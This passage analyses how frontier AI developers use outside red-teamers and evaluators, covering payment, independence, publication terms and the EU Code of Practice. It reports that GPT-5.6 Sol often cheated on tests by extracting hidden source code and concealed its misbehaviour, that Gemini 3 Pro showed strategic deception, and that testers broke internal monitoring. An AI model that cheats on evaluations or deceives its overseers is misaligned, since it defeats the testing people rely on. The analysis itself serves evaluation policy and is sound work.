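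OpenAI and Google say they have dealt with the most obvious version of this problem. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the money because of what OpenAI calls their "organizational philosophy". Google told the Future of Life Institute that it pays evaluators to compensate them fairly for their time, and that it has measures to keep payments from depending on their conclusions.

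Such a rule prevents a developer from withholding a fee after a bad report, but the developer can still choose not to hire the same group again. In Gujarat, too, auditors were presumably concerned about next year's business as well as this year's fee.

In its summer 2026 survey, the institute asked each company whether it had commissioned tests of dangerous capabilities from organisations with no financial or governance ties to it (question 17). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered yes, and Z.ai answered no.

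Some of those answers are hard to reconcile with the wording of the question. Google answered yes but said that it pays its evaluators. Meta listed Scale AI, which tested whether Meta's model resisted harmful requests. Meta had bought 49% of Scale in 2025 and hired Scale's chief executive to lead Meta's own AI work. Scale may have tested the model very well, but it has financial ties to Meta.

Question 18 asked companies to characterise each evaluator's independence, and the index prints answers only from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google said its due diligence covers governance and commercial dependency, but didn't go through its evaluators one by one. OpenAI sorted some of the outside evaluators it works with as follows:

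| Tie to OpenAI | Organisations that OpenAI says have no such tie |
|---|---|
| Financial | CAISI, UK AISI, METR |
| Governance | CAISI, UK AISI, METR, Irregular, Apollo Research, SecureBio |
| Material commercial dependency | CAISI, UK AISI, METR |

By implication, Irregular, Apollo and SecureBio have some financial tie to OpenAI, and OpenAI doesn't rule out that they depend on it commercially. Gray Swan and FAR.AI, which looked for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, appear on none of the three lists. OpenAI may have left them out, so their absence is only weak evidence that either has a governance tie.

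OpenAI also describes API credits inconsistently. Its 2025 post on external testing counts them as compensation, but OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that neither it nor the evaluators regard them as a financial incentive, because evaluators mainly use them for the evaluations. The second description is fair if a group can't use the credits for anything else, but a group that had to buy the same access might not be able to test the model at all.

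METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments or model evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR says on its *About* page that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use a significant amount of free model access. METR says independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate.

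Few organisations can afford to copy this policy. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. A new group that wants to test for harms to Roma communities, for example, would struggle to raise a thousandth of that sum, and a developer's fee may be its only way to fund the work.

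### Whether paid testers soften their findings

No published study has measured whether payment changes what AI red-teamers report. To test this, researchers would have to compare paid and unpaid groups of similar skill on the same model, and know which flaws the model had. There are a few individual cases, but they support different conclusions.

Google's paid evaluators rated Gemini 3 Pro's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", although Google's own red team had found only minimal uplift. The evaluators were evidently willing to describe the risk in more worrying terms than their client did. But Google wrote the published summary, so readers don't know whether the evaluators' own report was harsher than the summary.

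The best evidence of softening comes from METR, which takes no payment. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed how four companies used AI internally. It acknowledges that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced its judgement. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions companies requested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

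METR stands by its conclusions, and an unpaid evaluator that wants to protect a good relationship might reasonably do all of this. But refusing a fee clearly doesn't remove the pressure, because METR can't assess a company's internal models without the company's cooperation, which donors can't provide.

METR has also published criticism of its partners. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and framing, and said its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

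In March 2026 a METR employee found several new vulnerabilities after spending three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. In October METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. METR published accounts of both exercises.

Outright suppression of findings is probably less common than leniency in close decisions. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the decision about how to score cheating had an unusually large effect. The model often cheated on the test tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. When METR counted those attempts as failures, it estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks about 11 hours long. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR discarded the attempts and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

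An evaluator that wanted to please its client could choose the most convenient figure and defend the choice on technical grounds. METR published all three and said none was a robust measurement. Requiring evaluators to choose their scoring rules before they see the results would help with smaller decisions of this kind, though few people would have planned for this much cheating.

Comparing paid and unpaid testers of the same model would be another useful check. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio, CAISI and UK AISI all tested biological capabilities, while Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI tested cyber capabilities. OpenAI could see whether the paid groups regularly found less than the government ones, but the public mostly can't because, according to OpenAI, some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, including CAISI and UK AISI for some of their work.

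### What the contracts let testers publish

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Under these terms, testers can use their work for research, publication and teaching, but not commercially, and they can't disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission. OpenAI must also approve any publication in writing beforehand.

The definition of confidential information largely determines what testers can publish. It covers the outputs of any model or version that isn't public on the planned publication date, along with anything the tester discovered by using it. When OpenAI launches a model, results from the launched version are no longer confidential under this definition. Results from an early checkpoint or a helpful-only version may stay confidential indefinitely, because OpenAI seldom releases those versions. These results are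 often the most informative about what a model could do without its safeguards.

The excerpts also make the terms of the agreement confidential, so testers can't easily compare their pay or their publishing rights. Information that a tester already had is excluded from the confidentiality duties, but only if the tester can show they had it. The advocates described by Singh and colleagues kept quiet about a safety problem because they feared their non-disclosure agreements. They would have been safer with a dated record of the problem from before they signed. One excerpt ends most confidentiality duties, except those for trade secrets, after two years, when most users will have moved on to a newer model.

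There are good security reasons for some of this confidentiality. A jailbreak that works on a live product can help an attacker, and a developer may need time to fix it. A tester may also reveal a trade secret by accident. Evaluators have also been targeted. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only a few METR staff can see.

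OpenAI says it also reviews publications for factual accuracy. This can help readers, since an outside group may mistake a fault in its own software for a property of the model. But some judgments about accuracy depend partly on interpretation, such as whether a model "concealed" its misbehaviour or merely failed to mention it, and OpenAI has an interest in the outcome.

The main objection is that the right to approve also lets OpenAI refuse. The published clause doesn't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusal or set a deadline for its decision. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so the complete agreements may do both.

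METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that OpenAI uses its right to block conclusions sparingly. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and wouldn't judge METR's conclusions. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone, and it published its finding that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

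An informal understanding is least reliable when the findings are worst, which is when the public most needs to see them. A developer's veto over publication can also distort the public record, even if every tester reports exactly what they found. Suppose one evaluation in five reaches an alarming conclusion and developers block half of those. Alarming conclusions will then make up 11% of published evaluations instead of 20%.

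Companies reported different publication terms to the Future of Life Institute. The table combines the summer 2026 survey with the institute's late-2025 comparison.

| Model | What evaluators may publish | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, 2026) | Tests they run themselves on the released model; earlier work needs approval | Summaries and excerpts, with OpenAI having the final say |
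| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic, 2026) | Findings, after review and possible redaction | Its own summary |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google, 2026) | Google selected no option that lets evaluators publish | Its own summary, with Google having the final say |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | Findings, after review and possible redaction | Not stated |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai, 2025) | Findings, without approval, after release | Not stated |

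Google's terms look the most restrictive. Under the terms in its survey answer, the public depends on Google's account of its evaluators' work, though the evaluators may have permission that the answer doesn't mention. OpenAI at least shows evaluators its summaries before release so that they can correct false statements, but it can still leave things out.

METR tried another arrangement for its Frontier Risk Report that let companies protect secrets without controlling its conclusions. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft one week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response to their comments.

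The companies still had considerable power. Each could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. Future agreements could require METR to announce withdrawals, though fewer companies might then join. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says companies removed some interesting supporting details that the report doesn't flag.

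The Japanese report on METR's six-person team at Anthropic describes more recent terms, under which Anthropic has no veto over the publication of the team's risk analysis. Letting a developer only remove dangerous details, within a fixed period, would address most of the security reasons for review, but the developer could still decline to invite the evaluator back.

### Early access is worth money too

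Weeks with an unreleased model can be more valuable to a tester than the fee. A researcher can prepare a paper for the day of the launch, and a security firm can learn which of its products the new model will make obsolete. A start-up named in a system card can show the card to investors. Ahmad and colleagues call the problem of giving chosen testers this advantage "picking early winners".

OpenAI's contract terms bar testers from using confidential information for anything except the work they were hired to do, and let them reuse their own results only for non-commercial purposes. These terms could stop a firm from selling a database of attacks on an unreleased model. But the firm's engineers would still remember what they learned, and it would be hard to prove that a later product relied on that knowledge.

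The benefit also goes to the same groups repeatedly. An organisation that tests one model learns how the developer works and builds tools that fit its systems, so it is a safer choice for the next model than a rival without that experience, even if the rival's staff are just as good. OpenAI could reduce the advantage by delaying testers' other publications about a model until a few weeks after its public release, but that would also delay useful research.

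Access to unreleased models is therefore a reward that a developer can withdraw at any time. Unlike a fee, it doesn't appear in an organisation's accounts. An evaluator that lists its funding but not its history of access has disclosed only part of what it stands to lose.

### Harm to the testers

Ahmad and colleagues warn that red teaming can reduce testers' productivity or cause them psychological harm, especially if they belong to marginalised groups. Their remedies include fair pay, consent and mental-health support.

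Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red-teaming differs from content moderation. Moderators see harmful material that others have made, while red-teamers have to play the abuser to get the model to produce it. They compare this with the work of actors, therapists and conflict photographers, and suggest borrowing the methods those professionals use to protect themselves. Their argument relies on these comparisons, so it doesn't show how many red-teamers are harmed.

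Developers most need the judgement of the groups at greatest risk from the work. STAR's raters were more likely to recognise hate speech when it targeted their own group, so a developer that acts on this evidence will ask people to spend hours reading insults about themselves. The developer can limit the damage by keeping sessions short, letting people refuse a subject without losing pay, and recruiting enough raters to share the work.

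An hourly rate can cover breaks and counselling, but a prize doesn't pay for the time testers need to recover, and it rewards those who keep going when they should stop.

Confidentiality can make it harder for testers to recover from reading disturbing material. OpenAI's published terms require testers to hold confidential information "in strict confidence". The terms make exceptions for legal orders and for information that is already public, but the excerpts include no exception for talking to doctors or therapists. A developer that expects testers to read disturbing material could add that exception in a single sentence.

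## How findings reach the release decision, and what the rules require

The developer usually sees far more of the testers' work than the public does. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the groups that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Google their analyses, the prompts they used and the model's answers. Google's experts were available during the testing to understand the methods and findings.

The transcripts let Google check a tester's claims. If a group reports that the model helped plan an attack, Google's staff can see whether the dangerous step came from the model or from the tester.

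### From a transcript to a decision

OpenAI asks testers to record their findings in a format its staff can sort. Ahmad and colleagues say a record usually includes the prompt and the answer, the type of harm, a risk level on a fixed scale (such as low, medium or high), and notes on how the tester chose that level. The notes help when testers from different fields, such as a chemist and a linguist, mean different things by "high".

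OpenAI's staff then check whether an existing policy covers each example and, if so, whether the model's answer breaks it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or change how they want the model to behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the developer may disagree about what is acceptable. The developer settles these disagreements because it writes the policies.

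At Google, subject experts rated the severity of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers using the company's internal harm frameworks and safety policies. They also noted whether any answer crossed a critical capability level, Google's term for the point at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Google passed the findings to its model development and product policy teams and reported them in its governance processes.

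Google tells a model's developers the general results of its internal release tests but withholds the individual prompts. Otherwise the developers might train the model to pass those prompts, and it could still fail similar ones. The same precaution would make sense for findings from outside groups.

Thresholds largely determine how Google responds to test results. For each critical capability level, Google sets a lower alert threshold, meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyber attacks in Google's internal tests, so the company decided to test cyber capabilities more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Google released the model because the model hadn't reached the critical level.

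Google can also accept a risk that outsiders have found. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind says external evaluators saw a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts agreed that users might occasionally encounter this when the model acted as an agent. But they thought it very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model wasn't good enough at hiding its actions or understanding its own situation. In Google's tests of those abilities, the model had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 on situational awareness.

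That is a reasonable argument for releasing Gemini 3 Pro, but it depends on the model being weak at stealth. A later model that was equally prone to deceive but better at stealth would be more dangerous, even if outside testers reported the same rate of deception. Google had no explicit criteria for accepting this kind of risk because it considers the research too new, so the decision relied more on its experts' judgement than a decision about biology or cyber risks would have.

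### GPT-4o and the user's voice

The clearest case of red teaming changing a product involves GPT-4o, which occasionally answered in the user's own voice. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says that more than 100 outside red-teamers tested the model from early March to late June 2024. Together they spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries.

OpenAI divided the testing into four phases. Ten people tested early checkpoints in the first phase, and 30 tested versions with some safeguards in the second. In the third and fourth phases, 65 people tested the model, first with improved safeguards and then in near-final versions in the iPhone app. This gave OpenAI several chances to change the model and have outsiders test it again.

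The system card says only that OpenAI observed the voice imitation "during testing". Ahmad and colleagues, writing a few months later, credit red teaming with the discovery. They treat the imitation as both a safety problem, because someone could use an imitated voice for fraud, and a product fault, because users expect the assistant to keep the voice they chose.

OpenAI's response had several parts:

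- It allowed the model to use only preset voices, which it had created with voice actors.
- It trained the model on examples that used those voices.
- It built a separate classifier that listens to the model's speech as it is generated and blocks it if the voice doesn't match the preset one.

In OpenAI's internal evaluation, the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice, and 96% of its flags in English were correct. OpenAI warned that the classifier might cut off more conversations than necessary in other languages.

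A classifier can get a perfect score on a limited set of samples and still fail on others. If OpenAI had used 300 samples, for example, a classifier that missed 1% of voice changes would have had about a 5% chance of catching them all. OpenAI acknowledged that the model itself still had the weakness, but considered the remaining risk minimal because the classifier would end the conversation.

This finding was unusually easy to act on. Any voice other than the preset one was wrong, so nobody had to decide how much imitation was acceptable, and a program could check the rule automatically. A finding that the model was slightly more patronising to people with certain accents would have been much harder to turn into a rule. The red-teamers' recordings helped a little with that kind of problem too. Because they covered many voices and accents, OpenAI used them to create tests of whether the model's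 abilities and refusals were the same for different speakers.

### What the gpt-oss reviewers changed

In the 2025 gpt-oss review, outside reviewers changed a test of the model, not the model itself. OpenAI was about to publish the model's weights, after which anyone could retrain it and OpenAI could never withdraw it. Testing the model's refusals would have shown little, because an attacker could remove them.

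*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff acted as attackers to test an open-weight model. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. Then they trained it to search the web for biological information and to solve hacking challenges.

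They wanted to know whether the retrained model would reach the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

OpenAI says the outside reviewers exposed gaps relevant to the decision and led it to change the final retraining process. Its published reasons for declining some of their recommendations also matter, because declining a suggestion for a good practical reason, such as cost, can still leave the risk estimate too low. The most important declined recommendations to check are those that might have made the retrained model more capable.

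SecureBio supplied a second kind of outside evidence. On four of its biology tests, the retrained model performed about as well on average as OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had placed below the High level. It scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, when R1 could also browse the web. The tests didn't include two newer Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, because they came out after SecureBio had finished.

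OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but wouldn't greatly advance them. It hadn't retrained the competing models for harm, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This bias makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is a safer error than making it look less dangerous.

Wallace and colleagues say that these results contributed to the decision to release the model. They add that the paper doesn't make the final judgement about risk, which also depends on threat models and safeguards. The reviewers could improve OpenAI's evidence, but OpenAI made the decision.

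### Comparing a jailbreak with a stereotype

A developer that receives five outside reports has to decide which problems to fix first. This is difficult because testers from different fields measure different things, as the results for Gemini 3 Pro show.

| Area | What outside testers reported | What Google's critical level concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Time savings for trained users, little or no help for others | Extra expected harm on a severe scale |
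| Radiological and nuclear | "Moderate" potential for misuse on a four-step scale | Extra expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyber | Faster than people at some tasks, weaker on hard ones | Extra expected harm on a severe scale |
| Sabotage of AI research | More capable than earlier Gemini models, but inconsistent | Automating or greatly speeding up AI research |
| Deception | Substantial tendency in limited circumstances | Undermining human control; exploratory, with no acceptance criteria |
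| Radicalisation and democratic harms | Low rate of overtly harmful answers | No level for this rate; the nearest one concerns manipulation |

Google makes the reports comparable mainly by having its own experts judge what each would mean for severe harm. The extra expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the increase in the chance of success, times the harm a success would cause. Google doesn't publish this formula.

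Suppose 20 groups a year try to carry out an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and the model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 1.5%. The expected number of extra deaths is 20 × 0.005 × 1,000, or 100 a year. If the model raised the chance to 3% instead, it would be 400 a year.

If a tester reports only that the model "saves time", someone at the developer has to guess which of these figures is closer, and that guess may affect the result more than anything the tester found. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the outside group that covered radiological and nuclear risks judged whether answers were accurate and usable. It didn't measure how much the model would help an attacker, which was what Google's threshold depended on.

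The thresholds can change too. Google's critical level for CBRN used to concern giving attackers with few resources significant help that substantially increased their ability to cause mass casualties. In September 2025 Google revised its framework, and the level now concerns additional expected harm on a severe scale. Before the revision, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold. At first Google couldn't rule out that it had also reached the critical level, but later analysis satisfied the company that it hadn't. Gemini 3 Pro, a later model assessed under the revised framework, didn't reach even the alert threshold.

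Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Deep Think on one set of laboratory questions, and their scores on a virology test didn't differ significantly. Google says the new framework reflects real-world harm more accurately, which may well be true. But a reader who compared only the threshold results would wrongly conclude that the newer model knew less about biology.

### Findings without a threshold

Even with an imperfect threshold, a developer knows when it has to act. After Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the cyber alert threshold, Google had to prepare a response. When outside researchers tested the same model on democratic harms and radicalisation, Google passed the results to the relevant teams for monitoring and for mitigation "where necessary", but didn't specify what result would make it necessary.

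Rating individual answers can also hide harms that are small but common. Suppose employers use a model to screen two million job applications a year, and it unfairly rejects one in 1,000, or 2,000 people. An expert who reads any one of those conversations will see a polite, plausible rejection and rate it as low severity, while a single answer about nerve agents will always rank at the top for severity.

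The lack of a threshold also makes it harder to tell whether models are getting safer. Next year's testers may use different prompts and count different answers as harmful, and the developer has no fixed standard for comparing the results.

Google already has launch thresholds for child safety, which its expert teams developed, so developers can set thresholds for at least some societal harms. Disagreement may make thresholds unsuitable for others. A 1% limit on stereotyping, for example, would be arbitrary, and a developer might stop working on the problem once its model reached 0.9%. Without agreeing on a number, a developer could still promise a written response whenever testers find that a model treats one group significantly worse than another.

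### When outside and internal results agree

Google compared outside testers' results for Gemini 3 Pro with its own and found them consistent for CBRN, cyber and the sabotage of AI research. This agreement is less reassuring if both sets of tests could have gone wrong in the same way.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model exceeds a dangerous threshold. Its internal test misses 30% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls to 7%. If it then passes an outside test with the same error rates but independent errors, the probability falls to about 2%. If the outside test always makes the same mistakes as the internal one, the probability stays at 7%.

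Google's outside groups chose their own methods, which makes them less likely to make the same mistakes as Google. But they tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google also ran its full set of CBRN tests on an earlier version, so both could have missed a change in the final model. To address this, Google ran a few more CBRN tests and measured the final version's capabilities, which hadn't materially changed. Capability scores are less useful for detecting a change in how readily the model refuses harmful requests.

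Outside evaluators and the developer may also agree after testing different things. The outside evaluators tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research. Google's internal test for that section of its report used ordinary research-engineering tasks, such as making a training program run faster. Both found limits to what the model could do, but a model that is poor at long engineering projects might still be good at inserting a subtle error into someone else's project.

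A wide range of results can fit a conclusion as broad as "some help, but not enough to cause severe harm." Google decided whether two such results were consistent, as it did with the "moderate" rating for radiological and nuclear misuse.

Outside results are often most valuable when the developer has no comparable results of its own. For example, an outside red team covered chemistry for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google's experts didn't run an open-ended assessment of chemical risks. Google called the outside results on radicalisation and democratic harms for Gemini 3 Pro a "useful complement" to its own tests. A developer that values outside testing mainly as confirmation may undervalue this work, because there are no comparable internal results for it to confirm.

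### What the EU Code asks for

Google decided for itself how much outside testing to arrange and how much weight to give it. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models must by law assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a voluntary code, published in July 2025, that companies can follow to show that they comply. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't listed as a signatory. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law.

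Under the safety chapter, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks before they release it. These are large-scale risks from the most capable models. There are two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. Among other conditions, it mustn't score materially higher on relevant tests of capability.
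- The developer has searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and has failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception could matter because even a willing developer may not get the evaluator it wants, as OpenAI found with METR and GPT-5.5.

Appendix 3.4 sets out what evaluators need, and Appendix 3.5 extends those conditions to external evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers against both appendices.

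| Subject | What the Code says |
|---|---|
| Qualifications | Expertise in the risk and technical skill in evaluating models; for example, a relevant PhD, a widely used test of one's own or three years' work in the field |
| Access | Adequate for the test, including the model's reasoning, internal signals or a helpful-only version where appropriate |
| Information | Instructions given to the model, relevant training data and earlier test results, as appropriate |
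| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests; at least 20 business days "is appropriate for most" risks and methods |
| Other resources | Adequate computing, staff and engineering support |
| Security | Suitable protection for information and, where necessary, an agreement to keep commercial secrets |

The Code therefore sets no minimum number of days. It gives 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example, and a developer can argue that a particular test needs less. The two to three weeks that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 and Google reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro are shorter than the example. This doesn't prove that either company departed from the Code, and Google might argue that Gemini 3.1 Pro was similar enough to an earlier model to qualify for the first exception.

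An evaluator's independence is harder to assess than the time it was given. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. This doesn't ban fees, but a small firm that earns most of its income from one developer presumably depends on it, while a firm with 20 clients probably doesn't depend on any one of them. If regulators applied the definition strictly, some of the specialist companies that now do much of this work might not qualify.

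The Code requires a mix of expertise, since an evaluator must know both the risk and how to test models. A hacker with no knowledge of biology, for example, wouldn't qualify to evaluate biological risk. But a developer doesn't have to use a mix of institutions. It could hire four commercial firms, or one firm with enough specialists, and never involve a university or a civil society group. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications also favour people with professional careers, and the visitor who noticed that a model knew nothing about Oscarville might have had none of those qualifications.

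The Code's requirements are also weaker for societal harms. Signatories must set measurable risk tiers for CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation, but may use different criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit. When they list a model's systemic risks, they must consider harms such as discrimination and damage to public mental health, but may conclude that these aren't systemic risks of that model. In that case, the Code doesn't require an outside evaluator for those harms.

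### What developers have to report

The Code gives the regulator, the EU's AI Office, much more information about outside testing than the public now has. By the time a signatory releases a model, it must normally send the office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. In the report, the developer must state whether and how outside evaluators influenced the release decision, why it chose them, and what access and resources they had. It must also include the evaluators' own reports where confidentiality agreements allow. If no outside evaluators tested the model, the developer must justify that.

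The public gets less information than the AI Office, because signatories have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive material. An outsider may therefore not know whether a red team's worst finding led to a new safeguard, even when the AI Office does.

The rules also apply after release. Signatories should give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. They must publish their criteria for choosing applicants, which few developers do now. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days. These protections would help a university group that wanted to study a model openly, but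 they come too late to influence the original launch.

Under the Code, a developer must not proceed as planned if the risk isn't acceptable. It has to withhold or restrict the model, improve the safeguards and assess the risk again. This is stronger than a duty to listen to outsiders, but the developer still makes the first judgement about whether the risk is acceptable, and a red team that disagrees has no veto.

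American rules rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including how much third-party evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also provides for disclosure of third-party involvement. Neither disclosure duty requires developers to choose testers with different kinds of expertise or from different kinds of institutions. California's law also focuses on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a developer could comply without mentioning any outside testing for stereotypes.

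The White House accord that several AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it can't require any mix of testers. A company could use only its regular evaluators, and only for the risks it already measures, without breaking the accord or either state's disclosure rules.
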